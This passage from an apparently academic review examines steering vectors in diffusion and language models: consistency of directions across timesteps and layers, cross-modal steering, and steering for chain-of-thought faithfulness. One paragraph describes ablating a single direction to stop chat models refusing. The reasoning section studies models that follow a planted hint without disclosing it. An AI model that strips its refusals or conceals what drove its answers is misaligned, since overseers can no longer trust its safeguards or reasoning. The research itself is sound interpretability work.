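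Kwon and colleagues reported that the same change worked on different images, had roughly twice the effect when doubled, and was roughly consistent across timesteps. They trained the edits on 40 timesteps and used them in runs of 1,000, applying 1/25 of the original change at each step. The edits therefore worked at timesteps between those seen in training. But in most experiments, a small network computed the change using the timestep as an input, so the change could vary between timesteps. They also edited only the early part of each run, until the estimated image contained nearly all the visual attributes of the original, so their result provides little evidence about late steps.

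Later researchers were more cautious about assuming a constant direction. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) joins the bottleneck activations from all timesteps into one vector, so an edit can differ at every step. *SCALEX* (2025) reports that the activations are noisy and depend heavily on the timestep, but that trained edit directions can stay consistent. Both can be true because an offset that depends only on the timestep would not change the edit directions.

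*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) compared bottleneck activations for images in the styles of different artists. The activations formed a separate cluster for each artist at all four noise levels tested, and the paper concludes that the bottleneck represents style stably. However, the clusters would stay separate even if they rotated between noise levels. A stricter test would check whether the boundaries between clusters at one noise level also separate the artists at another.

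The directions may also combine several features. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) scaled a smile direction like those of Kwon and colleagues and found that it also changed the person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender. They divided the change in the intended attribute by the average change in other attributes. For smiling, this ratio was 3.2 with Kwon and colleagues' method and 4.5 with directions that He and colleagues built from selected SAE latents. The edited faces' similarity to the originals, measured with a face-recognition model, was 0.24 with Kwon and colleagues' method and 0.57 with the SAE-based directions. A mixed direction could produce a smile at every timestep while its effects on hair or identity varied between timesteps.

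He and colleagues used one SAE for many timesteps, adding a learned timestep vector to each activation before encoding it. This method can raise or lower a latent's threshold but cannot change the direction the latent detects, so it is less flexible than TIDE. They trained the SAE only on timesteps 999 to 500, the noisier half of the process, so this study does not settle what happens late in generation either.

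### One direction at many layers

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing a single direction from the residual stream at every layer largely stops chat models from refusing requests. The experiment does not show that refusal has the same direction at every layer, because the result could be the same if refusal depended on that direction only in, say, layers 12 to 16. Removing it there would be enough, and removing it elsewhere would do little harm because it is only one direction among thousands.

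Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, looked at where such a direction is useful. They computed the difference between the two classes' mean activations at every layer and kept the one with the highest average cosine similarity to the others. They steered only at layers where the two means lay on opposite sides of zero along this direction. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, both means were near zero in the early layers, on opposite sides in the middle layers, and less separated towards the end. One layer's direction was therefore informative over a range of layers but not throughout the model.

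Requiring opposite signs makes sense for their method, which rotates each activation within a plane that contains the direction. If the class centres are at $+1$ and $-1$, half a turn swaps them. If a later layer has shifted both by $+2$, to $+3$ and $+1$, half a turn sends them to $-3$ and $-1$. Neither class normally has a value near $-3$, so steering there could easily damage the text. But the direction still separates the classes as well as before, and rotating around their midpoint instead of zero would solve the problem. A layer that fails the opposite-sign test may therefore hold the same feature with a different offset.

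In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, selective steering changed the response as intended for 74% of test prompts, compared with 13% for an earlier method that rotates activations at every layer. The text it generated also passed a fluency test at every angle in all eight models. Layer choice may not fully explain the improvement, because the rotation formulas differ too. The earlier method moves every activation to the same angle within the plane, which erases differences between inputs, while selective steering turns each activation by the same amount. Both formulas preserve the activations' length when the plane's two axes are perpendicular unit vectors, as the paper assumes, although Dang and Ngo say the older formula does not.

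The best layers to steer can also depend on the kind of token. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three models that generate words and images as one sequence of tokens with shared weights. They took steering vectors for eight concepts from text and added them to image tokens, and vice versa. They steered a block of layers centred roughly a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through each model.

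Steering the model UniAR at its middle layers with vectors from text had 84% of the effect on images that vectors from images had. In the other direction, the figure was 74%. Vectors from text steered images best at the middle layers in all three models, but vectors from images steered text best at early layers in UniAR and at late layers in the other two. Emotion transferred well in both directions, while the concepts of left and right hardly transferred. Concepts whose text and image vectors pointed in similar directions tended to transfer better.

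These percentages compare the vectors over each one's usable range of strengths, not at equal strength. Zeng and colleagues also added every vector at the layer it came from, so their experiments show transfer between kinds of token, not between layers.

Surkov and colleagues trained an SAE at layer 18 of FLUX and added its directions to the output of that layer and every later one. This produced the intended changes in example images, both in the four-step model and in a related model that took 25 steps. But the additions accumulate in the residual stream, which contains eleven copies by layer 28 if no layer removes them. The later additions may only make the first one stronger.

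A better test would take a vector from layer 10 and add it at one later layer at a time, with its strength adjusted to the size of the activations there. In a test of this kind, one Gemma latent's direction steered about equally well from several neighbouring layers, but that latent was chosen for its strong effect. If a vector works at layer 10 and fails at layer 20, the concept may have a new direction at layer 20, in which case the steering law predicts how the vector should change. Or the vector may have worked only because layers 11 to 20 computed something from it, and adding it at layer 20 skips that step. Comparing the original vector with a transported one and with one fitted at layer 20 would help distinguish these explanations.

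### Steering a chain of reasoning

Steering can also change how a model reasons. Venhoff and colleagues reported in 2025 that steering vectors could control particular kinds of reasoning in reasoning models and draw out more reasoning ability in base models. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to make models disclose more of what influenced their answers. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. A model that follows the hint without mentioning it leaves out part of its reasoning.

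They built steering vectors in four ways. The first was the difference in means between responses that mentioned the hint and responses that did not, and the second was the same difference for responses written from templates. For the other two, an optimiser searched for a vector that made the model likely to write a given text. In one text the model acknowledged the specific hint, and in the other it only resolved to consider any hints in the problem.

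Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, where it worked best on MMLU. On MMLU, the difference-in-means vector raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint from 62% to 89%. Among responses that chose the hinted answer, the share that did not mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. All four kinds of vector raised the rate of mentions by a similar amount, between 24 and 28 percentage points.

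Nguyen and colleagues also found that the optimised vectors were almost perpendicular to both difference-in-means vectors, with cosines between $-0.04$ and $0.04$ in all three models. They conclude that similar behaviour does not require a shared direction. But these cosines come from GPQA, where steering Gemma with the difference-in-means vector raised mentions by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. As in Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiment, vectors with hardly any effect would also produce similar behaviour. Cosines between the vectors that worked on MMLU would be much better evidence.

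Nguyen and colleagues also compared vectors from different layers, choosing each layer by how well a probe there could predict mentions of the hint. For Gemma, they used layer 3 for BBH (a set of reasoning puzzles), layer 10 for MMLU and layer 15 for GPQA. The BBH vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the MMLU vector, yet it also steered the model on MMLU. The two directions may be unrelated but have the same effect. Or layers 4 to 10 may turn the first direction into the second, as the steering law allows, in which case both vectors change the same feature.

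Vectors from deeper layers were much more similar. The GPQA vector from layer 15 had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with a vector from layer 27 that combined all three datasets, and vectors for two different hints had a cosine similarity of 0.82 even though they came from layers 15 and 41. After the early layers, the direction in this model seems to change far less than Henry's concepts typically did.

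This agreement may be partly an artefact, because the vectors average activations over whole responses and a few very large coordinates can dominate such averages. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, two vectors for mentioning different hints had a cosine of $-0.84$, which would be surprising if the cosine mainly measured shared meaning.

The study also gives a reason not to use a probe to choose steering layers. Across the four hints on GPQA, the probe's AUROC had no clear relationship with the effect of steering. In the largest Gemma, the hint with the highest AUROC had the smallest effect. The steering layer differed between datasets, so it is impossible to tell how much of the stronger result on MMLU came from the questions and how much from steering at layer 10.

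Nguyen and colleagues added each vector at every generated token, so the total effect could come mostly from the first few sentences, from the point where the model considers the hint, or from the end. Steering only the first, middle or last third of each response would show where it matters. Researchers could also build one vector from early tokens and another from late ones, then add each at both early and late positions. The effect might even reverse between positions, as it did when Lampinen and colleagues added the same factuality direction before and after a long conversation about chakras.
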